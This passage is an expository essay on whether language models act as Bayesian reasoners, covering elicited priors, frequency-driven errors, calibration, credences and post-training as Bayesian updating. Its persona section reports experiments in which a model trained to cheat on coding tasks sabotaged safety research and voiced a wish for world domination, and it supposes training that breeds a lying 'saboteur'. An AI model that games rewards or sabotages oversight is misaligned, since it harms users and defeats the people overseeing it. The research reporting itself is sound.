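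The argument is short. Suppose that at some step the hypothesis h already follows the prior. The learner generates data d from p(d | h), so the pair (h, d) follows the joint distribution p(h) × p(d | h). The next learner draws a new hypothesis h′ from the posterior given d, which is a conditional distribution of the same joint distribution. The new hypothesis therefore follows the prior too:

Σ p(h′ | d) × p(d) = p(h′), summing over all possible data d

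Statisticians call this procedure Gibbs sampling. It redraws each part of the pair in turn, given the other. If the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, it gradually converges on the prior, regardless of its starting point.

For example, suppose the learners give the 0.8 coin a prior probability of 0.3 and the 0.2 coin a prior probability of 0.7, and each learner sees one toss. A learner picks the 0.8 coin with probability 0.63 after a head and 0.10 after a tail. If the first toss comes from the 0.8 coin, the first four learners pick that coin with probabilities of 0.52, 0.37, 0.32 and 0.31, which approach the prior of 0.3.

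The result depends on learners sampling their hypotheses. Griffiths and Kalish found that when learners instead choose the most probable hypothesis, the outcome depends on the amount of data as well as the prior. In the example, such learners would choose the 0.8 coin 50% of the time in the long run if each saw one toss, and 10% of the time if each saw two.

### Lifespans, coins and a colony on Mars

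In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used a version of GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 as every learner in the chain. In their illustration, they prompt the model for the age a random 20-year-old man might reach, and it outputs 65. A program then picks a random age between 1 and 65, say 51, and the next prompt is about a 51-year-old. They told the model to give only a single value. For each quantity, they ran 100 chains of 12 steps at a temperature of 1 so that the answers would be samples.

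Zhu and Griffiths chose quantities for which Griffiths and co-authors had already run the procedure with people. Six were everyday quantities: men's lifespans, film takings, film running times, the lengths of poems, the reigns of pharaohs and the baking times of cakes. The others were the bias of a coin and the strength of a cause. GPT-4's distributions for the everyday quantities peaked in about the same places as people's. The main difference was in the pharaohs' reigns, which people overestimate and for which GPT-4's estimates were more accurate. They had to compare the distributions by eye because the human data were available only as graphs.

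The experiment on causes offers better evidence, because it used the elicited prior to predict a separate set of answers. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 how many DNA fragments were active with and without a certain protein, and asked it to estimate how strongly the protein switched a gene on or off. They then asked about samples of other sizes and compared the answers with Bayesian predictions based on the elicited prior and on a uniform prior. For proteins that switch the gene on, the root-mean-square error was 0.19 with the elicited prior and 0.21 with the uniform prior. For proteins that switch it off, the errors were 0.27 and 0.26 respectively, although the elicited prior's predictions correlated better with GPT-4's answers (0.79 against 0.72). The uniform prior did nearly as well overall, so these results only weakly support the details of the elicited prior.

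Zhu and Griffiths also used the method for events that GPT-4 usually declined to predict. They gave it a year for human-level AI, asked when superhuman AI would follow, and repeated the process as before. The final median answer was 2042. Similar chains gave 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

### Habits that look like priors

The method assumes that the model is approximately Bayesian, as Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge. A chain that settles down doesn't confirm this, because many non-Bayesian rules also produce chains that settle down. Suppose a program always adds ten years to the year in the prompt. It uses no information about AI. But if each new prompt uses a random year between 2024 and the program's last answer, as in the experiment, the answers settle into a distribution with a median of about 2043, only a year later than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may not have followed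 such a rule, but its median alone can't exclude that possibility.

The coin experiment has the same problem. GPT-4 was given ten tosses and predicted the number of heads in another 100, and the predicted proportion became the coin's bias for the next ten tosses. Over the 12 steps, the answers spread out until most were close to 0 or 1, which resembled the human results. A program that repeated the observed share of heads would also produce this pattern. Given ten heads in a row, it would predict 100 heads, and every later toss would be heads. After 12 steps, roughly two-thirds of its chains would be stuck at exactly 0 or 1. So the U-shaped distribution might be GPT-4's prior over coins, or GPT-4 might just have repeated the frequencies in its prompts.

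It is also hard to tell when a chain has converged. Zhu and Griffiths used a Mann–Whitney test, which mainly detects whether answers have moved up or down. The test indicated convergence at the first step for the coins, although the distribution kept spreading, and only at step 11 of 12 for film takings.

Even if a model were perfectly Bayesian, the researchers could recover the wrong prior if it assumed a different likelihood from theirs. Their program picks a random moment in a man's life, so any particular age is less likely to come up if he lives longer. A Bayesian who knew this would give more weight to shorter lifespans. But the prompt asks about "a random 20-year-old man", and an actuary reading it would only rule out deaths before 20. If the model answered as the actuary would, the chain would converge on a distribution proportional to h × p(h), where h is lifespan and p(h) is the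 prior. This distribution favours longer lives than the prior does. If the prior had a mean of 75 years and a standard deviation of 15, the chain's mean would be 78. The distortion would be larger for quantities that vary more relative to their mean.

The Bayesian assumption can be tested directly. If the year in the prompt only rules out earlier years, it shouldn't change the odds between two later ones. For example, GPT-4's odds of superhuman AI arriving in 2070 rather than 2080 should be the same whether the prompt puts human-level AI in 2030 or 2060. A program that adds about ten years to the year in the prompt, with some random variation, would fail this test. The order effects and drifting forecasts in other experiments are good reasons not to assume GPT-4 would pass.

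### The prior a model states and the prior it uses

A more direct approach is to ask a model for its prior. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) did this for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. It asked a language model for the mean and standard deviation of each weight, using 100 rewordings of the task, and combined the answers into one prior. Standard statistical methods, rather than the language model, then updated this prior on real data.

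One task was to detect urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes, using a dataset of 78 people and 371 labelled days. Priors from all three language models gave better accuracy than an uninformative prior at every training set size. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation because the dataset was private. Capstick and colleagues estimate that using the language models' priors would have saved more than six months of labelling.

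They also tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the three, used its stated prior when making predictions. They told it to act as a linear model, gave it random inputs with no worked examples, and calculated which weights best fitted its predictions. Repeating this 500 times gave a distribution of implied weights. They compared this distribution with the stated prior using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and can't exceed 1. The statistic ranged from 0.15 for a thyroid dataset to 0.39 for the infections. The implied weights were often centred near zero, so the model's predictions reflected less information about the task than its stated prior did.

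Capstick and colleagues then added real examples to the prompt. On a diabetes dataset, the new implied weights were close to the posterior that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own implied prior, but on a heart disease dataset they were not. On two other datasets, GPT-3.5-turbo no longer imitated a linear model well enough for a comparison.

Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model contains the relevant knowledge but can't use it when predicting in context. They also suggest that the stated prior may not reliably represent the model's knowledge. The stated prior is useful in either case, as a prior based on a medical textbook might be, but its usefulness doesn't show that the model uses it for anything else.

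### When the right answer is unlikely text

A prior over text should also affect a model's mistakes, according to McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*. They begin with Bayes' rule:

p(output | input) ∝ p(input | output) × p(output)

A coded message has only one correct decoding, so if the likelihoods are exact, every other output has a likelihood of zero and p(output) has no effect. A network's likelihoods are probably inexact, which allows p(output) to cause errors. For example, GPT-4 wrote "changed" when it decoded a sentence in which names "were chanted for security reasons". Suppose a model gives the coded word a likelihood of 0.9 if the original was "chanted" and 0.05 if it was "changed", and that the prior probability of "changed" in that sentence is 50 times that of "chanted". Multiplying likelihood by prior then favors "changed" by 2.8 to 1.

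McCoy and colleagues tested five models on 11 tasks. One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a high-probability sentence, but 13% when it was a low-probability one, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" On reversing a list of words, GPT-4's accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. On swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, accuracy ranged from 83% for probable answers to 2% for improbable ones.

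The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in web text, and GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages for each. Its accuracy was below 3% for every other shift, although the decoding method is the same. Given one message with a shift of 10, it produced lines from *Hamlet* instead of the correct answer, a sentence about a university professor. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model that can extract almost no information from its input produces text that is probable in general.

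The account also predicted that the probability of the output should matter whenever the model is unsure of the answer, but that the probability of the input should matter only when the model needs experience with that particular input. As predicted, the input's probability had little or no effect in most tasks, but it had a large effect when the models had to give the birthdays of public figures, which they could only know from training.

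Common answers can win even after a model has worked out the correct one. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*, asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to decode "jogjefm" by moving each letter back one place. It wrote the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l in the correct order, then gave the answer as "infield". The correct answer, "infidel", begins with the token "inf", but the model chose the more likely token "in". Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on this task and two others:

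| Llama 3's accuracy | Counting letters | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Prompt adds "do not rely on your prior knowledge" | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The extra instruction contained no information about the answers, so the original model must have been capable of doing better at counting and acronyms. The fine-tuning used only 2,000 to 8,000 examples, and none of the test answers appeared among them. Fine-tuning helped less with multiplication and with writing out a given number of letters, where every correct answer is rare text. Before fine-tuning, the model counted best when the answer was a multiple of ten. Afterwards, that advantage disappeared, and accuracy fell as the lists got longer.

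Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reduced the influence of the prior. Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to assemble letters into unfamiliar tokens, which would improve the cipher and acronym results for a different reason. In either case, the model had already written the correct letters when it made the "infidel" error, so a Bayesian with accurate likelihoods would have been nearly certain of the correct word.

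The researchers also looked for the prior inside the model. They asked the model to guess answers before it had seen any coded text, then compared these guesses with the answers each layer favoured after it was given the text. Most layers matched the guesses on nearly every question or on almost none. But two attempts to suppress the prior by adjusting a single direction in the model's internal activity brought no significant improvement, so the prior doesn't seem to be a separate component that researchers can easily switch off.

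### Reasoning models and misleading associations

Explicit reasoning reduces these errors but doesn't always remove them. Step-by-step prompts raised GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers, but McCoy and colleagues still found effects of both task frequency and output probability. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1, an early model trained specifically to reason, did much better than earlier models on many of the same tests but made the same kinds of errors.

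In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits two scientists except for one fact that rules out one of them. For example, a model might have to choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi when the description includes "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The researchers also asked about these facts separately, to check whether the model knew them.

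| Model | Errors with less reasoning | Errors with more reasoning | Errors with more reasoning when the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 6.2% |

More reasoning reduced errors a lot for Claude and DeepSeek, a little for GPT-5.2 and not at all for Gemini. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates may not be comparable with the other models'. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, errors almost disappeared, so the main difficulty was recalling and applying the right fact.

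Models can also overlook a decisive fact in the prompt. If someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances. On 500 everyday questions like this, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues explain such errors with a model in which common associations from training outweigh the evidence in the prompt. In every setting, every language model they tested chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous of the two. With more reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 8.2% of such cases and in 13.5% of the others. These results contradict the simplest version of the explanation, that models prefer famous names.

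Their own theory concerns narrower associations, such as the link between a scientist and a prize. This could be right, but they couldn't count how often such links occur because they didn't have access to the training data. In its simplest form, the theory also assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weights of the two candidates. A model that fits this assumption has a prior but doesn't update it on the decisive evidence, as Bayesian inference requires.

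### The size of a frequency effect

A system can favor common answers without doing Bayesian inference. McCoy and colleagues point out that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. For example, a spellchecker that replaces one in five rare words with a similarly spelled common word makes more errors on rare words, without weighing any evidence.

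Bayes' rule also predicts the size of the frequency effect. If the prior odds in favour of the wrong answer rise tenfold and the evidence stays equally strong, the model's odds in favour of that answer after seeing the input should also rise tenfold. If they only doubled, the effect would be smaller than Bayes' rule predicts. Researchers couldn't detect this difference from accuracy figures, but they could from token probabilities. They could estimate the prior odds from the model's guesses before it sees the input, as Zhang and colleagues did, and check whether the odds after the input rise in proportion.

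Users can benefit from knowing about the frequency effect without settling this question. A model's output needs more careful checking when the correct answer could be an unusual name, number or phrase, especially if the model gives a more common alternative.

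## Is a probability over words a degree of belief about the world?

A language model's probability for a sentence measures how likely the sentence is as text, which can differ from the probability that the sentence is true. Researchers have tried to obtain degrees of belief from models by adding up the probabilities of different wordings of an answer, by asking the model to state a probability, and by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". These methods can yield useful forecasts, but nobody has yet shown that any of them measures a state that functions as a belief.

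### Three ideal answers about one coin

Wagner and Abend distinguish three meanings of "the probability of heads", which correspond to three tasks, each with its own ideal output. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers who describe its tosses put "heads" in 75% of their texts, perhaps out of habit.

| Task | Measure of success | Ideal probability for "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text about a toss | log loss on what writers put | 0.75 |
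| Name the side that will land up | share of correct answers | 1 |
| Give the chance of heads | log loss on real tosses | 0.60 |

A model can be perfect at answering questions or predicting text and still forecast a coin toss worse than if it assumed the coin was fair. An answerer that always gives "heads" is right on 60% of tosses, while one that gives "heads" only 60% of the time is right on 52%. But always giving "heads" makes a terrible forecast, because a probability of 1 for heads has an infinite log loss as soon as the coin lands tails. The perfect text predictor's 0.75 probability of heads has an expected loss of 1.05 bits per toss, compared with 0.97 for a forecast of 0.60 and 1 for assuming that the coin is fair.

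A prompt may also leave the writer's aim unclear. Wagner and Abend treat a text as the work of a speaker with beliefs and an aim, so the probability of a reply is an average over the aims the speaker might have. Suppose a prompt makes it equally likely that the writer saw the toss and is reporting it, or didn't see it and is guessing. Reporters write "heads" 60% of the time and sensible guessers always do, so the ideal text predictor gives "heads" a probability of 0.80. A coin with a bias of 0.80, described only by reporters, would produce the same figure, so nobody could recover the coin's bias from the 0.80 without knowing how common each kind of writer is.

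A small change in a prompt's wording can change the task from predicting text to answering a question. Hu and Levy claimed in 2023 that a perfect model should give "is" and "are" each the same probability after the fragment "The keys to the cabinet" as after a question that quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to follow. Wagner and Abend disagree, because the question has a single best answer. If "are" is the more frequent continuation, a good answerer should give it a probability close to 1, even if writers use it only 80% of the time. On this view, the gap that Hu and Levy found between the two prompts is not a defect in the models.

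### One meaning, many wordings

Even if a corpus matched the world perfectly, a model would have to divide the probability of an event among all the ways of describing it. Suppose a model is asked how a coin toss came out. It gives "Heads" a probability of 0.25, "It landed on heads" 0.20, "The coin came up heads" 0.15, "Tails" 0.30 and "It was tails" 0.10. The most likely single reply is "Tails", although the replies that mean heads have a total probability of 0.60. Researchers call this surface-form competition. The usual remedy is to group the replies by meaning and add up the probabilities in each group. This works well for coin tosses but less well for a reply like "probably heads" or a long reply that describes many events.

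Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, used this kind of sorting to test whether models are calibrated over meanings. For each question, they sampled many answers at temperature 1 and had a second language model reduce each to a short form, so that "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" counted as the same answer. They used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if the most common answer is right for 70% of the questions where its share is 70%, and likewise for other percentages.

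Developers don't train base models to be calibrated, but log loss gives a reason to expect calibration. Suppose a model has 70% confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Its loss would drop by 0.033 bits per question if it made every wording of its top answer a little less likely, and every other answer more likely, until its confidence reached 60%. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this general kind would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

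To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. This is plausible for short answers, but much less so when the model writes out a chain of thought first, because the final answer depends on reasoning it hasn't done yet. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not necessarily when they reasoned first. Their theory also gives no reason to expect calibration after post-training, when developers are no longer just minimising log loss on text.

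Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Only the base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. These results support the proposed mechanism, but the researchers have fully proved only its first step. For the later steps, they have the experiments and proofs of weaker claims.

### Calibration after post-training

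Earlier work looked at questions with a one-token answer, such as multiple choice. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, among other works, as evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are usually calibrated. According to Wagner and Abend, this research has generally found that instruction tuning makes calibration worse.

They call it a category error to interpret this as a failure, because the output probabilities of a model that aims to give its best guess were never supposed to equal its chance of being right. If a post-trained model always answers "heads" for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, its measured confidence is 100% and its accuracy is 60%, which looks like severe overconfidence. Yet the model might still say "60%" if someone asked for the chance of heads.

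This argument shows that a model may still contain accurate information about the odds even when its sampled answers are poorly calibrated. Showing that it does takes a separate measurement. Wagner and Abend cite a 2023 comparison by Tian and colleagues, in which the probabilities that models stated were better calibrated than their output probabilities. The argument also does little to help users who ask a chatbot the same question twenty times and treat the share of matching answers as its confidence, because that share will often be too high, whether or not "overconfident" is the right word.

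### What calibration doesn't show

Good calibration on a set of questions is weaker evidence of belief than it may seem. If half the statements in a true-or-false quiz are true, a program that gives every statement a 50% probability of being true is perfectly calibrated without reading any of them. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in every answer on a quiz with equal numbers of history and chemistry questions. If it gets 90% of the history questions and 50% of the chemistry questions right, it is calibrated on the quiz as a whole but underconfident in history and overconfident in chemistry.

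A model's measured calibration also depends on which answers are counted as correct. Log loss rewards a model for predicting the answer a text gives, whether or not that answer is true. If most quiz books repeated the same mistake, a good text predictor would be confident in the mistaken answer, and a researcher who graded it against one of those books would find it well calibrated.

A model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Stephanie Lin and colleagues raised this possibility in 2022, and Keeling and Street (2024) discuss it in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. The model's numbers would then be reliable, but they would reflect the confidence of a character it was playing. This makes no difference to someone who only wants good forecasts, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the model is being honest about its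 own confidence.

### Asking for the number

Wagner and Abend recommend that models include explicit probabilities in their answers, which they call second-order prediction. If a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads, the accurate answer to "What is the chance of heads?" is "60%", so the ideal answerer and the ideal forecaster no longer differ. The number also refers directly to the event, so we don't need to add up the probabilities of different wordings.

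They concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated and that listing options with their probabilities becomes impractical for long outputs, such as stories. But they see these as limits of current models rather than of the method. Developers can train a model to state better numbers, but they would have to change the corpus or the loss to remove a bias towards "heads" from its output probabilities.

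A more serious weakness is that the stated number may not guide the model's choices. Suppose a model outputs a 10% probability that a command will delete a user's files, then runs the command without making a backup. A different estimate may have guided the action, the model may give the files little weight, or the choice may not have involved an estimate. The choice alone can't distinguish these explanations, because choices depend on goals as well as probabilities.

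A fairer test would fix the stakes. A model that is instructed to maximise its expected winnings, and states a 60% probability of heads, should pay 0.55 for a ticket worth 1 if the coin lands heads, and refuse to pay 0.65. If it did the opposite, its stated probability would be a poor guide to its behaviour, however well calibrated it was. Scoring stated probabilities against real outcomes during training could make them better forecasts without connecting them to the model's choices. There is some evidence of a gap in an older model. Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo's predictions drew on less information than the prior it stated.

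### Can sampled probabilities be coherent?

A stated probability is text that the model selects or samples. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this guarantees the stated probabilities will be incoherent. In his example, events A and B can't both happen, and the model is uncertain between three hypotheses about their chances. The model states a number with probability equal to the total weight of the hypotheses that imply that number.

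| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis with weight 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis with weight 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Another hypothesis with weight 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each hypothesis is coherent, but the most likely answers to the three questions are not coherent together, since they make "A or B" less probable than B alone. If the model instead samples its answers in separate conversations at a temperature of 1, the numbers will add up correctly only about 17% of the time. Goldstein contrasts this with a person who has the same uncertainty and reports the weighted averages, which are always coherent. He infers that a model is open to Dutch books, and argues that its choices between actions can be exploited too. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) also reports that language models are exploitable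 in these ways, but describes the violations as "amenable to intervention".

The example doesn't justify the word "never". A next-token predictor could give nearly all its probability to "21%" when asked about A, to "25%" for B and to "46%" for "A or B". It could also write down the three hypotheses and work out the averages before answering. Goldstein assumes that an ideal model would remain uncertain about which number to state, and argues that accurate prediction of the training text encourages this. That is a good reason to expect incoherence from a base model, since different writers state different numbers. But post-training can reward stating the average, for example if developers score each stated probability by its squared distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not). Whether a model's numbers are coherent would then depend on how it was trained, not just on the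 fact that it predicts tokens.

Goldstein allows that a model might avoid the problem within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. We could then ascribe agency to the model during that conversation but not to the underlying model. Consistent with this, Filbry and colleagues found far fewer violations when related questions came in the same conversation.

### Credences from "yes" and "no"

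A model's token probabilities might be coherent even when its answers are not. In a simpler example of Goldstein's, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked if A is true, 0.4 for B and 0.8 for "A or B". If it always gives the more likely answer, it answers "no" for A, "no" for B and "yes" for "A or B". These answers contradict each other, even though the three probabilities are consistent.

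Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to define credences from such probabilities. One asks the model "Is it the case that p?" and adds up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and of all those that dissent. Then

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent)

If the assenting replies have a total probability of 0.40 and the dissenting ones 0.10, the credence is 0.80. The remaining 0.50, which might belong to refusals or changes of subject, does not affect the credence.

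The formula gives a number for any language model, but Hofweber and colleagues don't think every model has beliefs. They hold that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a chef. The standard for a base model's internal states is how well they help predict the training text, so a false picture of the world would be fine if it led to better predictions. They conclude that base models are generally "arational", meaning that the norms of rationality don't apply to them. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard, and the model may then have beliefs that ought to be coherent.

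For credences, the argument relies on a theorem that James Joyce proved in 1998. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Its Brier score, the sum of the squared distances between its credences and the truth, is 0.52 whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 in both cases, and a lower score means greater accuracy. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever happens. If the aim is for a model's credences to be close to the truth, that is a reason for them to be coherent.

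The 60% coin is a problem for this proposal. If developers train a model to give correct answers, it will do best by always answering "yes" when asked whether the coin will land heads, and the formula then gives it a credence of 1. The training that is supposed to turn the model's states into beliefs therefore also makes the probability of "yes" a worse measure of the strength of those beliefs. A base model's probability could be closer to 0.60, but on this account a base model generally has no beliefs to measure. Developers might avoid the problem by rewarding calibrated answers instead of correct ones.

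Hofweber and colleagues also describe a companion experiment in which they trained a model on partly synthetic text with a controlled amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities appeared to track that amount. The researchers see this mainly as a sign that norms of rationality have some effect, but a model that only predicts text should also track contradictions in its corpus.

They don't think the norm of Bayesian updating applies to current language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. If they are right, an experiment that treats a prompt as evidence can show whether a model's outputs follow Bayes' rule, but breaking the rule wouldn't make the model irrational. This position is harder to defend for a model that reads search results or the output of its own programs before it answers.

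### Do the measurements track anything?

Keeling and Street think that researchers who say a model is 75% confident generally mean it literally. They can't just mean a token probability, because they attribute confidence in claims about films and logic as well as about which word comes next. They also can't just mean a useful number extracted from the model, because many of them want to build honest systems. For that, they need a fact about the model's confidence that its reports could match or contradict.

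Keeling and Street consider it plausible that models have degrees of belief but think the evidence is inconclusive. The best evidence comes from probes, small networks that researchers train to read a model's internal activity, which can predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model represents the information as a belief, or as something that comes in degrees. Goldstein also objects that beliefs normally combine with desires to produce actions, whereas a language model selects its outputs by their probability as text. However, the model might still weigh outcomes internally before it arrives at those probabilities.

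Keeling and Street's main worry is about measurement. They reject the formula that Hofweber and colleagues use, because it ignores replies like "unlikely" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the proposition. Hofweber and colleagues leave out these hedges so that they can check whether a model's hedging matches its credence, which they couldn't do if the hedges helped to define the credence. But because the formula counts only "yes" and "no", a model that replies "I'm not sure" with probability 0.90, "yes" with 0.09 and "no" with 0.01 would, strangely, have a credence of 0.90. Including the hedges isn't easy either, since there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into one number. The result would also depend on how the question is worded, and Keeling and Street see no good reason to prefer one wording to another with the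 same meaning.

Counting repeated answers is also an imperfect way to measure a model's credence. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, researchers may infer a credence of about 95%. But that share depends on the temperature and on whether the software discards unlikely tokens before sampling, neither of which is a fact about the model. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no tokens discarded would avoid this distortion, but they still see no established reason why the share of answers should equal a credence. The two should differ if a model always gives its best guess, as with the coin, because it would repeat that guess even when unsure.

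A stronger belief should also be harder to change. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context to the prompts, accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when other agents in the prompt agreed on that name.

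Changing an answer when several others disagree can be reasonable, so the fall doesn't prove that the model had no beliefs. Thirty correct answers out of thirty don't imply near-certainty either, because a model that was right 90% of the time on a given question would still have about a 4% chance of answering it correctly all thirty times. But Xu and colleagues found a better predictor of which answers would withstand disagreement. They asked roughly eight related questions for each fact and ranked the facts by how reliably the models answered them. For the reasoning version of Qwen3, pressure from other agents lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on the top 35% of facts and by 22.6 points on the bottom 35%. The model had given the right answer every time for the facts in both groups, so counting repeated answers could not have revealed this difference.

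## Does further training update the prior as evidence would?

Post-training updates a model's distribution as Bayes' rule would only under idealised conditions. If developers use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the best possible result is the base distribution updated by Bayes' rule, with reward in place of log likelihood. Some researchers think that post-training changes which characters a model is likely to play, as if each training example were evidence about who is speaking. This would explain several surprising experimental results. However, the outcome of actual training also depends on things that shouldn't affect a simple Bayesian update, such as the order of the examples.

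### A mixture of characters

A base model can continue a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum, so it must be able to imitate many kinds of writer. In *Simulators* (2022), Janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. One model can produce characters with opposite goals without having any of those goals itself. The characters aren't limited to people in the training data, because a prompt can describe someone nobody has written about before. Janus focused mainly on how a prompt selects a character, rather than on how post-training might.

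In symbols, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(k | x) × p(y | x, k)

Here p(k | x) is the probability, given x, that persona k is responding. Like any mixture, this one rules nothing out until someone specifies the personas.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model* applies the idea to post-training. It suggests that post-training refines a character called the Assistant, and that the refinements stay roughly within the range of personas the model learned from its corpus. In the Bayesian version of this theory, the hypotheses are the personas the Assistant might have, the prior comes from pretraining, and the evidence is the training examples. If the Assistant gives response y to prompt x in an example, each persona's weight is multiplied by the probability that this persona would have given y.

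Suppose that users ask for ordinary code, and that every response in the training data contains a security hole that nobody requested. With invented figures for three personas, Bayes' rule gives these weights:

| Persona | Chance of adding a security hole | Weight before training | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 1% | 98.9% | 77.3% | 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 20% | 1.0% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
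| Saboteur | 90% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 90.0% |

A saboteur probably also lies and gives dangerous advice, so a model that updated in this way would start to do both, even though no training example contained a lie or any advice.

Some evidence for the theory comes from how assistants behave. Anthropic reports that Claude expresses joy after solving difficult coding tasks, and that it once promised to deliver snacks to the company's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model to claim that it wears a blazer. But any model that had learned from human writing might make such mistakes, even if it had nothing like a set of distinct characters.

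Experiments on generalisation give more specific evidence. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states. Old bird names are good evidence of when a text was written, even though they are unrelated to the number of states.

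The third kind of evidence comes from models' internal activity. In Claude Opus 4.5, the same pattern of activity appears when the model withholds information and when it reads stories about characters who conceal their thoughts. This suggests that the model uses some of the same machinery to produce the Assistant as to represent people in stories. This finding doesn't show that post-training changes the weight the model gives each character by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

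### Reward in place of likelihood

Korbak, Perez and Buckley present an exact connection between post-training and Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). Let π₀(x) be the base model's probability for a response x, and r(x) the reward for that response. Training looks for the distribution π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(x) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

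The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the base model, and β sets the price of moving. To find the best π, define

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the first equation gives

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π, and the KL divergence in that term is smallest when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that the proof is mathematically the same as the one behind variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian posteriors.

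The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior over responses and exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood. For example, suppose a base model admits to being unsure in 1% of its responses, and those responses earn a reward of 1 while all others earn 0. If β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of 1 to 99 by e⁵, or about 148. The new odds are about 1.5 to 1, or a probability of about 60%. At 60%, the average reward is 0.60 and the penalty is 0.42, which leaves 0.18. If the model always admitted to being unsure, the reward would be 1 but the penalty would be 0.92, which would leave 0.08.

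Sometimes the reward is a log likelihood. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, π* is then exactly the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Sampling texts from the base model and keeping each one with that probability gives the same distribution without further training.

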